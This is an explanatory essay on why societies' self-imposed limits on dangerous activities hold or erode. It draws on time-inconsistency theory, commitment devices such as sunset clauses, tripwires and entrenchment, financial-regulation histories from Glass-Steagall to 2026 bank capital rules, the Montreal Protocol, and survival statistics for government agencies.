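# Designing Self-Binding Institutions for Powerful Technologies

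## What does it mean for a society to bind itself, and why is it hard?

A society binds itself when it acts now to make a limit harder for itself or its successors to abandon later. In 1933, after a wave of bank failures, the United States Congress passed the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated deposit-taking banks from firms that dealt in securities. In 1999 Congress repealed the provisions that had kept one company from owning both. Economists still argue over whether the repeal did harm, but the sequence is common. A society adopts a limit while a disaster is fresh, and years later other people, under other pressures, find the limit burdensome and drop it. For nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and very capable AI systems, the question is whether any institution can keep a limit in place after the alarm that produced it has faded.

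A society's limits on itself are hard to keep partly because governments change and lobbies work hard to weaken them. But a limit can also fail while the same well-meaning people stay in office and nobody deceives them.

### Why a good plan stops looking good

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it looks best in advance but no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out. The classic account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They called a policy consistent if, in every period, the policymaker picks whatever is best given what has already happened and expects later policymakers to choose in the same way. They found that such a policy generally does worse than a rule fixed beforehand, even when everyone agrees on the goal and the policymaker knows the size and timing of every effect.

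One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, but once there are houses, dams and levees become worth their cost, and the government will build them. People can foresee this, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. If the government could rule out levees beforehand, there would be no houses and no levees.

The algebra is short. Let S be social welfare over two periods, π1 and π2 the government's policies, and x1 and x2 what private people do. Because people look ahead, x1 depends on π2 as well as on π1. A government that waits until period 2 treats x1 as history and chooses π2 so that

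(∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂π2) + ∂S/∂π2 = 0.

A government that could fix π2 at the start would add one more term to the left-hand side before setting it to zero:

(∂x1/∂π2) × [∂S/∂x1 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂x1)].

The added term is the effect of the expected policy on what people do before it takes effect, which on the flood plain means how many houses they build. The two governments choose the same policy only if this term is zero. Similarly, a firm that expects a ban on a technology to lapse will hire staff and line up suppliers early, which increases the benefit of lifting the ban.

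Kydland and Prescott found the same pattern in patents, where a government gains by promising protection and then, once the invention exists, by withdrawing it. They also found it in inflation. In their model, unemployment falls only when prices rise faster than people expected. If a government tries this every year, people come to expect it, and the result is higher inflation with no less unemployment. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, described it as surprising that the problem arises even without a greedy despot or conflicting private aims, in a society of identical households.

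The problem does not require short-sightedness either. The policymaker in the model weighs the whole future, but he has no reason to take account of the effect that his choice has already had on other people's expectations. Short-sightedness is a separate source of inconsistency, and perhaps the more familiar one for limits on technology. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) observed that a traveller who expects to want the late film normally makes sure that his hotel room has a television. He was interested in the traveller who expects to want it and therefore asks for a room without one.

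### A worked example

Suppose a government has a ban in force. Lifting it would bring a benefit of 6 in year 1 and a harm of 10 in year 2, and the government counts anything in the future at half its value. In year 0, both the benefit and the harm are in the future, so lifting the ban is worth (6 − 10) × 0.5 = −2, and the government wants to keep it. In year 1, the benefit is immediate and only the harm is discounted, so lifting the ban is worth 6 − (10 × 0.5) = +1. The government then lifts the ban, even though nobody has learned anything new.

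Now suppose that in year 0 the government adds a breaking cost, which is everything a decision-maker loses by abandoning a limit, whether legal, political, financial or practical. With a breaking cost of 1.5, lifting the ban in year 1 yields 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the ban stays. If the technology then turns out to be more lucrative than expected and the benefit rises to 9, the gain from lifting before the breaking cost becomes 9 − 5 = 4. This exceeds 1.5, so the government lifts the ban, although lifting would still have looked like a mistake from year 0, at (9 − 10) × 0.5 = −0.5.

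A limit generally holds while the obstacles to breaking it and the losses from doing so outweigh the gain. The gain that matters is what the decision-maker expects to get at the time, which may have little to do with the gain to society. This rule explains nothing if an observer infers that the obstacles and losses were large just because the limit survived. Someone has to be able to estimate them separately, for example from the votes a repeal would need or the money at stake.

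The cost of breaking a ban can be too high. With these numbers, a cost of 5 would be about right, because the ban would then hold when the benefit is below 10 and be lifted when it is above 10, as the year-0 government would want. A cost of 20 would keep the ban until the benefit reached 25, two and a half times the harm. Schelling worried about this problem in the case of a smoker who arranges to pay a forfeit if caught smoking, then learns that he is terminally ill or that someone has developed a harmless tobacco. Schelling wanted such people to have a way out, but could not see how to provide one when the commitment was meant to rule it out.

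### Ulysses and the house buyer

The usual picture of self-binding comes from Homer. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and ignore whatever he says when he hears it. The social theorist Jon Elster built a theory on this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007) restates his definition that a person commits himself by acting now to leave himself fewer options later, where binding himself is easier than resisting would have been. Elster also required the binding to set off some process in the outside world, so a mere resolution does not count. *Ulysses Revisited* (Elster, 2000) lists the methods: remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or avoid learning that it exists.

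Verbeek thinks that a decision alone can do more than Elster allowed. A sensible planner does not reopen a plan without new information, and he has good reason to decide early if he distrusts his later judgement. Verbeek contrasts this with an eleven-year-old who finds girls revolting and foresees that in a few years he will not. The boy has no reason to bind himself, because what is good for him will really have changed. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students a related question about how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer the answer is easy, because Circe has told Ulysses what the song does, and he gives the crew their orders before he hears it. When a government proposes to lift a ban on a technology ten years after a scare, it may be giving in to temptation, or what is good for it may have changed, as it did for the boy.

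Schelling (1956) had treated commitment differently, as a bargaining tactic, writing in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." His example is a man who hopes to pay $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Going even a dollar above $16,000 would then leave him about $1,000 worse off than walking away, so a seller who knows of the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. In the terms of the rule above, the buyer has set a breaking cost of $5,000 against a gain that cannot exceed $4,000.

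Schelling also recognized that the seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer. The bet would then only have moved the haggling elsewhere. Bets with many people would be harder to undo, as would a contract with an institution that depends on its reputation for never renegotiating.

### Persons, governments and rivals

A person who binds himself can let somebody else enforce the commitment, but not every commitment has a willing enforcer. In his 1982 lecture, Schelling compared a loan with a vow. A lender will pursue a borrower who fails to pay, but nobody has a reason to complain when a man vows to do twenty push-ups before breakfast and stays in bed. A vow, in Schelling's words, needs "somebody with an interest in enforcing" it.

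A government that binds its successors is worse placed than a person who binds himself. Its successors never made the decision and may never have agreed with it, so Verbeek's point about honouring one's own plans has little force for them. Whether the living may rightly be held to such a decision at all is also disputed. Nor is there anyone outside the state to enforce the limit. The police, courts, inspectors and treasury that would do so are parts of the same state, and the government of the day appoints many of their staff and sets their budgets. In most systems, the next legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. Judges, officials and voters also hear the same arguments about jobs, revenue and foreign competition as the government does. Elster, who in 1979 had come close to treating constitutions as society's ropes, later doubted the comparison partly because societies lack an outside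 enforcer. The only outsiders he could name were bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, which can penalise a breach but not prevent it. A state can, however, divide power so that the people who want to lift a limit need the consent of others who answer to somebody else.

When rivals bind one another, as two states do under an arms treaty or competing companies do when they promise to hold back together, each is subject to an outside party that wants it to show restraint and will look for breaches. But each has more to gain from breaking the agreement when the other keeps it, because it can then take the lead, and fear that the other has already cheated adds to the temptation. The rivals can also release each other whenever both tire of the limit.

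### Four devices

A sunset clause makes a law or power expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Before that date, anyone who wants to end the law must get it repealed. On the date, ending it takes almost no effort, because it lapses unless those who want to keep it get it renewed. A sunset clause therefore weakens a limit when the date arrives, but it strengthens restraint when it applies to a dangerous power or to an exemption from a limit.

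Independent review is judgement by a body whose members, budget or publications the reviewed party does not control. It mainly affects the estimate of the gain. In the worked example, the government that receives the 6 also decides how much weight to give the harm of 10. A reviewer with no share in the 6 can publish the harm at its full size, and a government that still goes ahead may lose political support, which adds to the breaking cost. Verfassungsblog's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (2022), by Oren Perez, describes the climate advisory bodies of Britain and New Zealand in this way. Either government could cut its body's funding or leave its seats empty by ordinary means. Perez expects the bodies' public standing to make that politically damaging, but this depends on voters noticing.

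A tripwire is a measurable condition, set in advance, that requires a specified action once it is met. Writers on AI policy call a tripwire tied to a model's capabilities an if-then commitment. A tripwire moves the decision from year 1 back to year 0, so the official in year 1 only has to judge whether the condition holds, not whether restraint is worthwhile. An official who does nothing when the condition holds openly breaches the commitment and faces whatever disgrace or legal trouble follows. If the condition is vague, though, the official can deny that it has been met and break the commitment with little consequence.

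Entrenchment makes a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary law, for example by placing it in a constitution, so that repeal requires more votes, more time or the consent of more bodies. It doesn't reduce the gain from breaking the rule, so a large enough gain can still outweigh the added difficulty. Perez adds that entrenchment uses up scarce political capital and applies only within national borders. He also points out that hurdles can be physical. The mayor of Providence, Rhode Island, had speed bumps built across the city, and a successor who wants faster traffic will have to dig them up, whereas reversing a lower speed limit would have taken only a new ordinance.

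### What counts as lasting

The easiest test of a limit is whether the rule is still on the books. Legal databases make surviving rules simple to count, but a rule can stay on the books without having any effect.

Whether a limit's effect survives is the harder test. Hollowing out means leaving a limit formally in force while removing its effect through exemptions, delay, redefinition or lack of staff, and the rule about breaking costs explains why it is tempting. In the earlier example of a ban with a benefit of 6 and a breaking cost of 1.5, repeal is not worthwhile. Suppose an exemption would deliver 5 of the benefit and 8 of the harm, and would cost only 0.2 because few people follow exemptions. In year 1 it is worth 5 − 4 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the government grants it and the ban stays on the books. A device that guards only against repeal may therefore shift the pressure to hollowing out.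 Before 1999, the Federal Reserve partly hollowed out Glass-Steagall by letting bank holding companies deal in securities through subsidiaries, under a revenue cap that it raised in steps.

The last test is whether the limit held under real pressure. If lifting the ban in the example had brought a benefit of only 4, lifting it in year 1 would have been worth 4 − 5 = −1, and the ban would have survived even with a breaking cost of zero. A historian who found it intact decades later, with an entrenchment clause attached, might well credit the clause, although nobody had been tempted to lift the ban. Crediting the device requires a moment when somebody with the power to lift the limit stood to gain by it, and some reason to think that the device stopped them, rather than a change of mind or a shift in the market.

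## Why do limits weaken after the crisis that produced them, and when do they gain defenders?

In the worked example, the government's breaking cost stayed at 1.5, but real breaking costs change over time. In the months after a crash, a politician who wants to loosen the rules on banks risks losing his seat, but ten years later he may risk nothing. Breaking costs can also rise as a limit ages, if firms have built businesses that depend on it. Financial regulation is the best-documented case of falling breaking costs, because legislatures have repeatedly tightened it after crashes and then loosened it since the South Sea Bubble burst in 1720.

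### The regulatory sine curve

*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) uses the term "regulatory sine curve" for the way regulation tightens after a crisis and then weakens. It builds on Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which explained why small groups with a lot at stake usually beat large groups whose members each have a little. Suppose a rule costs twenty banks $100 million a year each and saves 100 million households $30 a year each. The households gain $3 billion and the banks lose $2 billion, but every bank will hire lobbyists and no household will. A crisis temporarily offsets the banks' advantage, because public anger makes it worthwhile for an ambitious politician to organise the households and get the law passed. Regulators then write the detailed rules half-heartedly and enforce them weakly, and eventually the legislature cuts the law back.

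Public attention usually fades first. Most voters find financial rules hard to understand and remote from their daily lives, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault*. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, pointed out that nobody could have campaigned against mutual fund regulation after Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, whereas banks could easily lobby over the size at which stricter supervision begins. Even pension funds and unions, which normally speak for investors, may side with the banks when curbing risky lending would eliminate jobs. Coffee therefore calls the prevention of systemic risk, the danger that one failure brings down other firms, a "political orphan".

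Rivalry gives the affected firms their best argument against limits. In 2007, when doubts about mortgage securities were already spreading, Citigroup's chief executive Charles Prince said that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." A bank that stopped would have lost business and staff to those that carried on. Governments reason similarly. In January 2025 the Bank of England delayed by a year its version of Basel III, the international standard for bank capital that followed the 2008 crisis, partly to see what the United States would do. Barr (2026), a member of the US Federal Reserve's board, feared in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* that a much weaker American version would set off a "race to the bottom" abroad.

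Delay also weakens limits, because a law that leaves details to regulators gives firms years to influence those details. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 in response to the 2008 crisis. Its Volcker rule barred banks from trading for their own profit, but lobbying held the rule up until July 2015. Section 956 told regulators to curb bonus schemes that reward reckless risk-taking. Their 2011 draft would have let each bank's board decide which employees below the top executives the rule would cover. They circulated another draft in 2016 but shelved the project under the next administration. Dropping an unfinished rule takes no vote and makes few headlines, so its breaking cost is close to zero. The pay rules still had some effect. Coffee says that many traders moved to hedge funds partly because they expected controls that never came. Kydland and Prescott built this kind of advance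 response into their model.

Some of what Coffee counts as decay may be repair. Critics of crisis legislation say that hurried laws are bad laws, and some want them to expire unless renewed. Coffee partly agrees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals, led to audit costs that small companies could hardly bear, and regulators and Congress soon relaxed the audit requirement. *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles* (2013) raises a different objection. It argues that governments should tighten rules in booms and loosen them in slumps, since strict new rules right after a crash squeeze credit when it has already collapsed. If so, governments usually make two mistakes, tightening after a crash and loosening when times are good.

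The curve is also weak because it has no fixed length. Parliament's ban on companies without a royal charter, passed in 1720, lasted about a century. By Coffee's account, Glass-Steagall held for roughly fifty years before it weakened, and Dodd-Frank for only a few. A cycle that can take eight years or a hundred will fit almost any history. Coffee saw no retreat in Europe by 2018, but he allowed that it might only be delayed. The mechanisms are easier to test than the curve, because one can look for each of them in a particular case.

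### Glass-Steagall, 1933 to 1999

The Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* describes the four sections of the 1933 banking law that separated commercial from investment banking. Sections 16 and 21 applied to banks and securities firms themselves, while Sections 20 and 32 applied to links between them through common ownership or shared directors and staff.

The Federal Reserve could weaken the Act because it decided what the word "principally" meant. Section 20 barred a bank from having an affiliate "engaged principally" in securities work, so an affiliate could do work forbidden to the bank as long as this wasn't its principal business. GAO's *Bank Powers*, a 1990 study by Congress's auditors, described companies set up on this basis. In 1987 the Federal Reserve let such affiliates earn up to about 5 percent of their revenue from otherwise forbidden securities. It raised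 the ceiling to 10 percent in 1989 and to 25 percent at the end of 1996.

The San Francisco Fed's *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers* reported that, before the last increase, the most active affiliates were already close to the 10 percent ceiling, which may have kept them from expanding into underwriting shares, where fees were much higher. Soon after Congress tried and failed to repeal the Act, the Federal Reserve proposed to ease the restrictions itself. When Citicorp merged in 1998 with Travelers, the owner of the securities firm Salomon Smith Barney, the Federal Reserve's reading of Glass-Steagall already allowed the combination. Congress repealed Sections 20 and 32 the following year, when they no longer prevented much. Sections 16 and 21 are still law.

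Glass-Steagall lasted as long as it did partly because it protected some firms from competition. Neither securities firms nor insurers wanted to compete with banks, so the financial industry was divided over repeal for years. Suárez and Kolodny (2011), in *Paving the Road to “Too Big to Fail”*, argue that policy depends heavily on whether business is united or divided, and Glass-Steagall fits that pattern. By the late 1990s, large firms on each side of the limit wanted to buy firms on the other, and the limit lost defenders. Savers had also been moving money from bank deposits into money market funds, and companies had been borrowing from investors instead of banks, so the limit cost banks more each year.

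Whether the repeal of Glass-Steagall did much harm is disputed. Brookings (2016) called the popular account, in which the repeal caused the 2008 crisis, a "morality tale". Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, which both collapsed that year, were investment banks of a kind the old law permitted. The law professor Arthur Wilmarth took the opposite view from Brookings in *Was Glass-Steagall's Demise Both Inevitable and Unimportant?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

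### Dodd-Frank and bank capital, 2010 to 2026

Dodd-Frank placed every bank with at least $50 billion of assets under stricter supervision. A 2018 law raised the threshold in stages to $250 billion, which exempted about two dozen banks, though the Federal Reserve could still apply the stricter standards to particular banks above $100 billion. The bill had support from both parties, and Coffee says almost everyone agreed that $50 billion had been too low. He was less sure about $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, was between the old and new thresholds, and Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before 2008, would have been too.

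The threshold may have contributed to its own removal. Banks just above a fixed threshold share a strong interest in raising it, while banks below it have little reason to defend it. A threshold set in dollars also becomes stricter as prices rise and the economy grows. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, used this argument in December 2026 for adjusting fixed-dollar thresholds every five years. The argument is reasonable, and indexing the threshold would have removed one of the banks' complaints in 2018.

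Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators decide how much a bank must have, and shareholders generally want less. In July 2023 American regulators proposed to complete Basel III by raising the requirement by 16 percent across the affected bank holding companies. According to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, the plan covered every bank with $100 billion or more. The banks lobbied hard. A 2024 version would have raised the requirement for the very largest banks by 9 percent. In March 2026 the regulators replaced the plan with one that, together with changes to the stress tests, would cut requirements by 4.8 percent for the largest banks, 5.2 percent for the next tier and 7.8 percent for smaller ones, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements*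 (2026). These figures cover slightly different groups of banks, but in under three years the regulators went from proposing an increase to proposing a cut.

The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 for the March proposals, with Barr dissenting. In September it approved the stress-test changes by the same margin, including a plan to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The capital rules were still not final at the start of December, but Bowman expected to finish them before the end of the year. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reported that the banks no longer expected major changes.

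Barr's dissent shows how a limit can shrink without anybody abolishing it. In November 2025 regulators relaxed a separate leverage limit, which caps a bank's borrowing regardless of how risky its assets are. Supporters said the change would hardly matter because the risk-based requirements would still hold. Infobae's *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital* (2026) put the official estimate of the effect on parent companies at a cut of less than 2 percent. Four months later the regulators proposed to relax the risk-based requirements too, which would weaken the safeguard that supporters had used to justify the first change. Barr estimated the combined reduction for the largest banks at 6 percent of one measure of capital, or $60 billion.

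Barr also objected to a change in the extra requirement for the most interconnected banks. The Federal Reserve had meant short-term wholesale funding, which lenders can withdraw quickly in a panic, to account for 20 percent of a bank's risk score. In practice it accounted for about 30 percent, because banks relied on such funding more than expected. The proposal would bring its weight back down to 20 percent. Barr thought the higher figure showed that the original problem was larger than the board had believed. He counted more than twenty material departures from Basel III in the American plan, though he conceded that each might be defensible alone. Meanwhile, the staff who supervise banks had shrunk by over 30 percent.

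Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve Board, made the case for the proposals in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals by Chair Jerome H. Powell* (Powell, 2026). He said that nearly two decades had passed since the crisis, that regulators should re-examine their rules at intervals, and that the plan for the largest banks kept their core requirements about the same. Another proposal would apply a lesson from the bank failures of 2023 by requiring more large banks to count the current market value of certain securities. The Federal Reserve (2026) added that capital would stay substantially higher than before 2008. If so, the sine curve does not fit bank capital, which had not returned to its pre-crisis level sixteen years after Dodd-Frank. Requirements may still fall further, but gradual changes make this hard to judge. The rating agency Fitch, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US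 Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*, expected no sharp drop soon but warned that the separate changes could add up.

### How a limit gains defenders

Some reforms get stronger after they pass. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows major American reforms after Congress had moved on. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended federal control of fares and routes. Airlines then spent heavily on hub airports, fleets and booking systems that made sense only if they could choose their own fares and routes. New carriers entered, several old ones went bankrupt, and the survivors no longer shared the same interests. No serious attempt to bring back the old system has succeeded.

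The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered tax rates and closed many tax breaks. Both parties backed it, and it looked as impressive as airline deregulation. But it left the lobbies intact, and few people had made investments because of it that a new tax break would spoil. Within a few years Congress was adding tax breaks again. In Patashnik's account, a reform tends to last if people commit money in reliance on it, if it creates new beneficiaries, and if it breaks up the alliance that opposed it. These conditions are a much better guide to whether a reform will last than the margin by which it passed.

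Political scientists call it policy feedback when a policy, once in force, creates supporters or opponents who affect its survival. Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver, in *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015), explained how a policy can weaken its own support by imposing unexpected losses on organised groups. Glass-Steagall imposed such losses on the banks as their customers left, and the $50 billion line imposed them on the mid-sized banks just above it.

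Dodd-Frank did gain some defenders. *After Dodd-Frank* (Ziegler and Woolley, 2015) found that while its detailed rules were being written, small advocacy groups joined with others in a "stability alliance", which kept the industry from dominating as much as it had in earlier reforms. One such group, Better Markets, sued the Federal Reserve in 2026, alleging that Bowman had met secretly with the heads of Wall Street banks over the capital rules. *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026) reported in November that the Federal Reserve had replied that nobody could sue over pending rules. The alliance probably slowed the retreat, but it stopped neither the 2018 law nor the 2026 proposals. Its members act from conviction and lose no income if a rule is repealed, whereas an airline with a hub in Atlanta would lose a great deal if Washington took back control of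 its routes.

Patashnik's argument is harder to apply to dangerous technologies than to airline deregulation, which removed a restriction. Firms naturally invest in new freedoms, but a prohibition gives them something to invest in only if they can sell something else instead.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, which destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The original text required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1999.

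DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when it no longer expected much further regulation. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs altogether. CFCs were a cheap commodity and the substitutes would cost more, so the substitutes would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. A few large chemical companies had the laboratories to develop them, and the treaty would give those companies a new market with fewer competitors. They had become the beneficiaries that Patashnik looks for, and the industry's opposition to regulation had lost its strongest member.

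The treaty also barred its members from trading in CFCs, and in some products containing them, with countries that stayed out. Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), argued that this changed the incentives of undecided countries. Suppose that staying out saves a country 4 but costs it 0.05 in lost trade for every member. With 40 members, the country loses 2 in trade and stays out, but with 100 it would lose 5, so it joins, which raises the cost of staying out for the remaining countries. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009. The trade clause wasn't the only reason, since a fund set up in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs also helped.

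Members could also tighten the treaty without negotiating a new one. They agreed to review the science at least every four years. They could speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, and the new schedule bound every member without further ratification. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment that each country had to ratify. In 1990 members replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

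We can learn rather little from the treaty's success about limits that are expensive to keep, because the United States had little temptation to defect. Barrett cites an estimate by its Environmental Protection Agency that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of well over $1 trillion even if it acted alone. Compliance also appears to have slipped later. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Later measurements traced a large part of the rise to eastern China, where foam manufacturers had apparently gone back to the cheaper chemical. Substitutes had won DuPont's support for the limits, but small foam factories could still save money by cheating. Emissions fell again after scientists and campaigners exposed the violations and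 the Chinese government cracked down.

### Coalitions and legal form

A limit's coalition may matter more than its legal form. The best evidence comes from comparing limits that had the same form but different fates. Airline deregulation and the 1986 tax reform were both ordinary statutes, but one fared better than the other. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases was a treaty, like the Montreal Protocol on ozone, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. Regular re-examination of rules can also either weaken or strengthen a limit. Powell defended the 2026 bank proposals as this kind of review, and the ozone treaty became stricter through it. The reviewers of bank rules heard mostly from banks that wanted lower requirements, while the ozone negotiators heard from chemical companies with substitutes to sell. The science was also getting more alarming in the ozone case, so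 the coalition explains only part of the difference.

Legal form still clearly affected how hard limits were to weaken. Raising Dodd-Frank's threshold took a majority in both houses of Congress, and the Senate would not accept a House plan to repeal the Volcker rule as well. By contrast, lowering capital requirements took the votes of only a few officials. Coffee argues that Europe had not retreated by 2018 because no single party can take control of the European Union in one election, so a lobbyist who persuades the French president still has to persuade Brussels. The drafting of the Montreal Protocol also mattered, because its trade clause helped to build the coalition that then protected the treaty.

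The main weakness of the coalition view as advice is that designers can rarely choose their coalition. The Montreal negotiators were lucky in their chemistry and in the small number of large producers. Dodd-Frank protected everybody a little, and better drafting could not have made depositors as strong a defender as DuPont. Coffee proposed that Congress create a defender, a permanent watchdog whose members would choose their own successors. A levy on the industry would fund it, and it might have the power to delay a weak rule for up to a year. He admitted that its real power would be its prestige and that Congress could abolish it at any time, so the watchdog would need defenders too.

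Designers have some influence over whether a limit gains defenders. They can make it take effect quickly, so that firms start investing in compliance before the lobbying is over. They can also penalise countries that don't join, as the ozone treaty did, and avoid drawing a line that gives a few dozen firms a common grievance. But if the dangerous version of a technology is also the most profitable, and nobody has a substitute to sell, the firms that know the most about it will probably all oppose the limit.

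## What do statistics show about which laws, agencies and constitutions last?

Glass-Steagall, airline deregulation and the ozone treaty are famous partly because of how they turned out, and a theory drawn from famous cases may fit few others. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik said that people think government programmes never end because they look at survivors such as Social Security and overlook the dull ones that ended. Some political scientists avoid this problem by listing every agency, programme or constitution of a given kind and recording when each ended.

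### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance that something ends this year given that it has lasted until now. If 5 of 100 new agencies close in their first year, the hazard for that year is 5 percent. Suppose 15 of the others are so new that the records stop before their second year. Statisticians call these agencies censored and leave them out of the second-year count, because nobody knows how they will fare. If 8 of the remaining 80 close in their second year, the hazard for that year is 10 percent, and the chance of lasting two years is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 percent. Counting the censored agencies as closures would wrongly lower that estimate to 72 percent.

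Leaving out agencies that have closed causes a larger error in the opposite direction, making agencies seem to last longer than they do. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) looked at 421 American agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 and found that only 27 had closed. His sample could not include any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973.

To find out what raises or lowers the hazard, researchers often use a Cox model:

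h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …).

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at age t. Each x is a fact about the agency or the year, such as whether a new party holds the White House, and the researcher estimates each b from the data. A fact makes no difference if its b is 0, and multiplies the hazard by exp(0.52), or about 1.7, at every age if its b is 0.52. A sunset clause would appear in such data as a jump in the hazard in each renewal year.

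### Age and political turnover

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the federal government's manual to list 426 agencies that opened between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had closed. He reported the share as 62 percent, but his counts come to 59 percent.

A U.S. agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was created. An increase of that size would raise a 5 percent yearly risk to about 8.4 percent and lower the chance of lasting ten years from 60 percent to 42 percent. The risk also roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress. It was highest when one party had created the agency while controlling both and the other party then took control of both. Britain had a similar pattern between 1989 and 2012, when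 ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had set up. British agencies that missed their performance targets were not at greater risk.

An agency's risk of termination also changes with age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that for American agencies the risk rises at first, peaks at about five years and then falls. Political scientists had often assumed instead that an agency is weakest at birth and gets safer as it gains supporters. The finding also contradicts the argument one could make that an agency is safest at birth, while the coalition that created it is still in office.

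They explain this by how politicians learn. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, and most evidence of an agency's quality comes from rare public failures. Suppose a sound agency fails publicly once in ten years on average and a bad one once in two years, and a politician initially thinks the two are equally likely. If failures come at random, the odds that the agency is bad after n failures in t years are 5ⁿ × exp(−0.4t) to 1. One failure in the first year makes her 77 percent sure the agency is bad, which may not be enough to act on. Two failures in two years make her 92 percent sure, and she closes it. Two failures in ten years leave her only 31 percent sure, so an older agency can survive a number of failures that would have led her to close a young one.

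The same reasoning predicts fewer closures when the government is short of money, because closing an agency costs money at first. The data fit this prediction, even though politicians nearly always defend closures as a way to save money.

### Programmes and laws

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed every federal domestic programme that began between 1971 and 2003, and found that Congress commonly ended programmes and also commonly restructured them without ending them. Congress was most likely to end, restructure or cut a programme when its party make-up differed a lot from that of the Congress that had created it. Patashnik, citing this work, put the chance that a programme changes or ends at 4 to 5 percent a year during its first decade. At 4.5 percent a year, more than a third would change or end within ten years.

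These results differ from Lewis's on the role of Congress. He found that a change of party control in the House had no clear effect by itself, while a change in the White House did. The difference may arise because Democrats held the House continuously from 1955 to 1995, which gave Lewis few changes of control to study. A measure of how far the party balance had moved would capture more variation. Another possible reason is that presidents can close many agencies without Congress, whereas most programmes need its funding.

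Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, asked why some major laws keep their original form while Congress soon strengthens or weakens others. They argue that the politics at enactment matter, especially whether the parties shared power and how far apart the House and Senate were. Lewis tested whether divided government at an agency's creation affected how long the agency lasted and found no effect. But amending a law differs from closing an agency, and Congress may amend a law to save it. The Montreal Protocol would look unstable in data on amendments, although its members changed it mainly to make it stricter.

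### Insulation from the president

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) examines five ways Congress can try to protect an agency from future presidents. Congress can create the agency by statute instead of leaving that to the president. It can exempt the agency from the president's power to reorganise the government, which presidents held for much of the period up to 1984. It can also let the agency bypass review by the White House budget office, give its heads fixed terms, or require members from both parties.

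Agencies with any of these protections lasted longer. Lewis estimated that an agency outside normal budget review had close to a 60 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20 percent for the rest. Requiring members from both parties more than doubled the chance. Fixed terms raised it only from about 25 to 35 percent, statistically the weakest of the five results. Fixed terms are also the closest thing in the data to removal protection, a rule that an official can be dismissed only for misconduct or neglect.

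Lewis thought insulated agencies last longer partly because they stay close to what the middle of Congress wants, which gives Congress little reason to close them. Fixed terms and party balance don't make an agency harder to close, yet agencies with them lasted longer even after he accounted for the other protections. He assumed that insulated agencies stay this close, because no measure of agency policy existed across agencies. If he is right, an insulated regulator is likely to last by staying acceptable to Congress, so its survival gives little assurance that it would enforce an unpopular limit.

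Boards and commissions were about a third as likely as agencies under a single head to last fifty years, and most agencies with fixed terms are boards or commissions. Combining Lewis's estimates suggests that a commission with both fixed terms and party balance would last about two and a half times as long as an ordinary agency, but one with fixed terms alone would last only about three-quarters as long.

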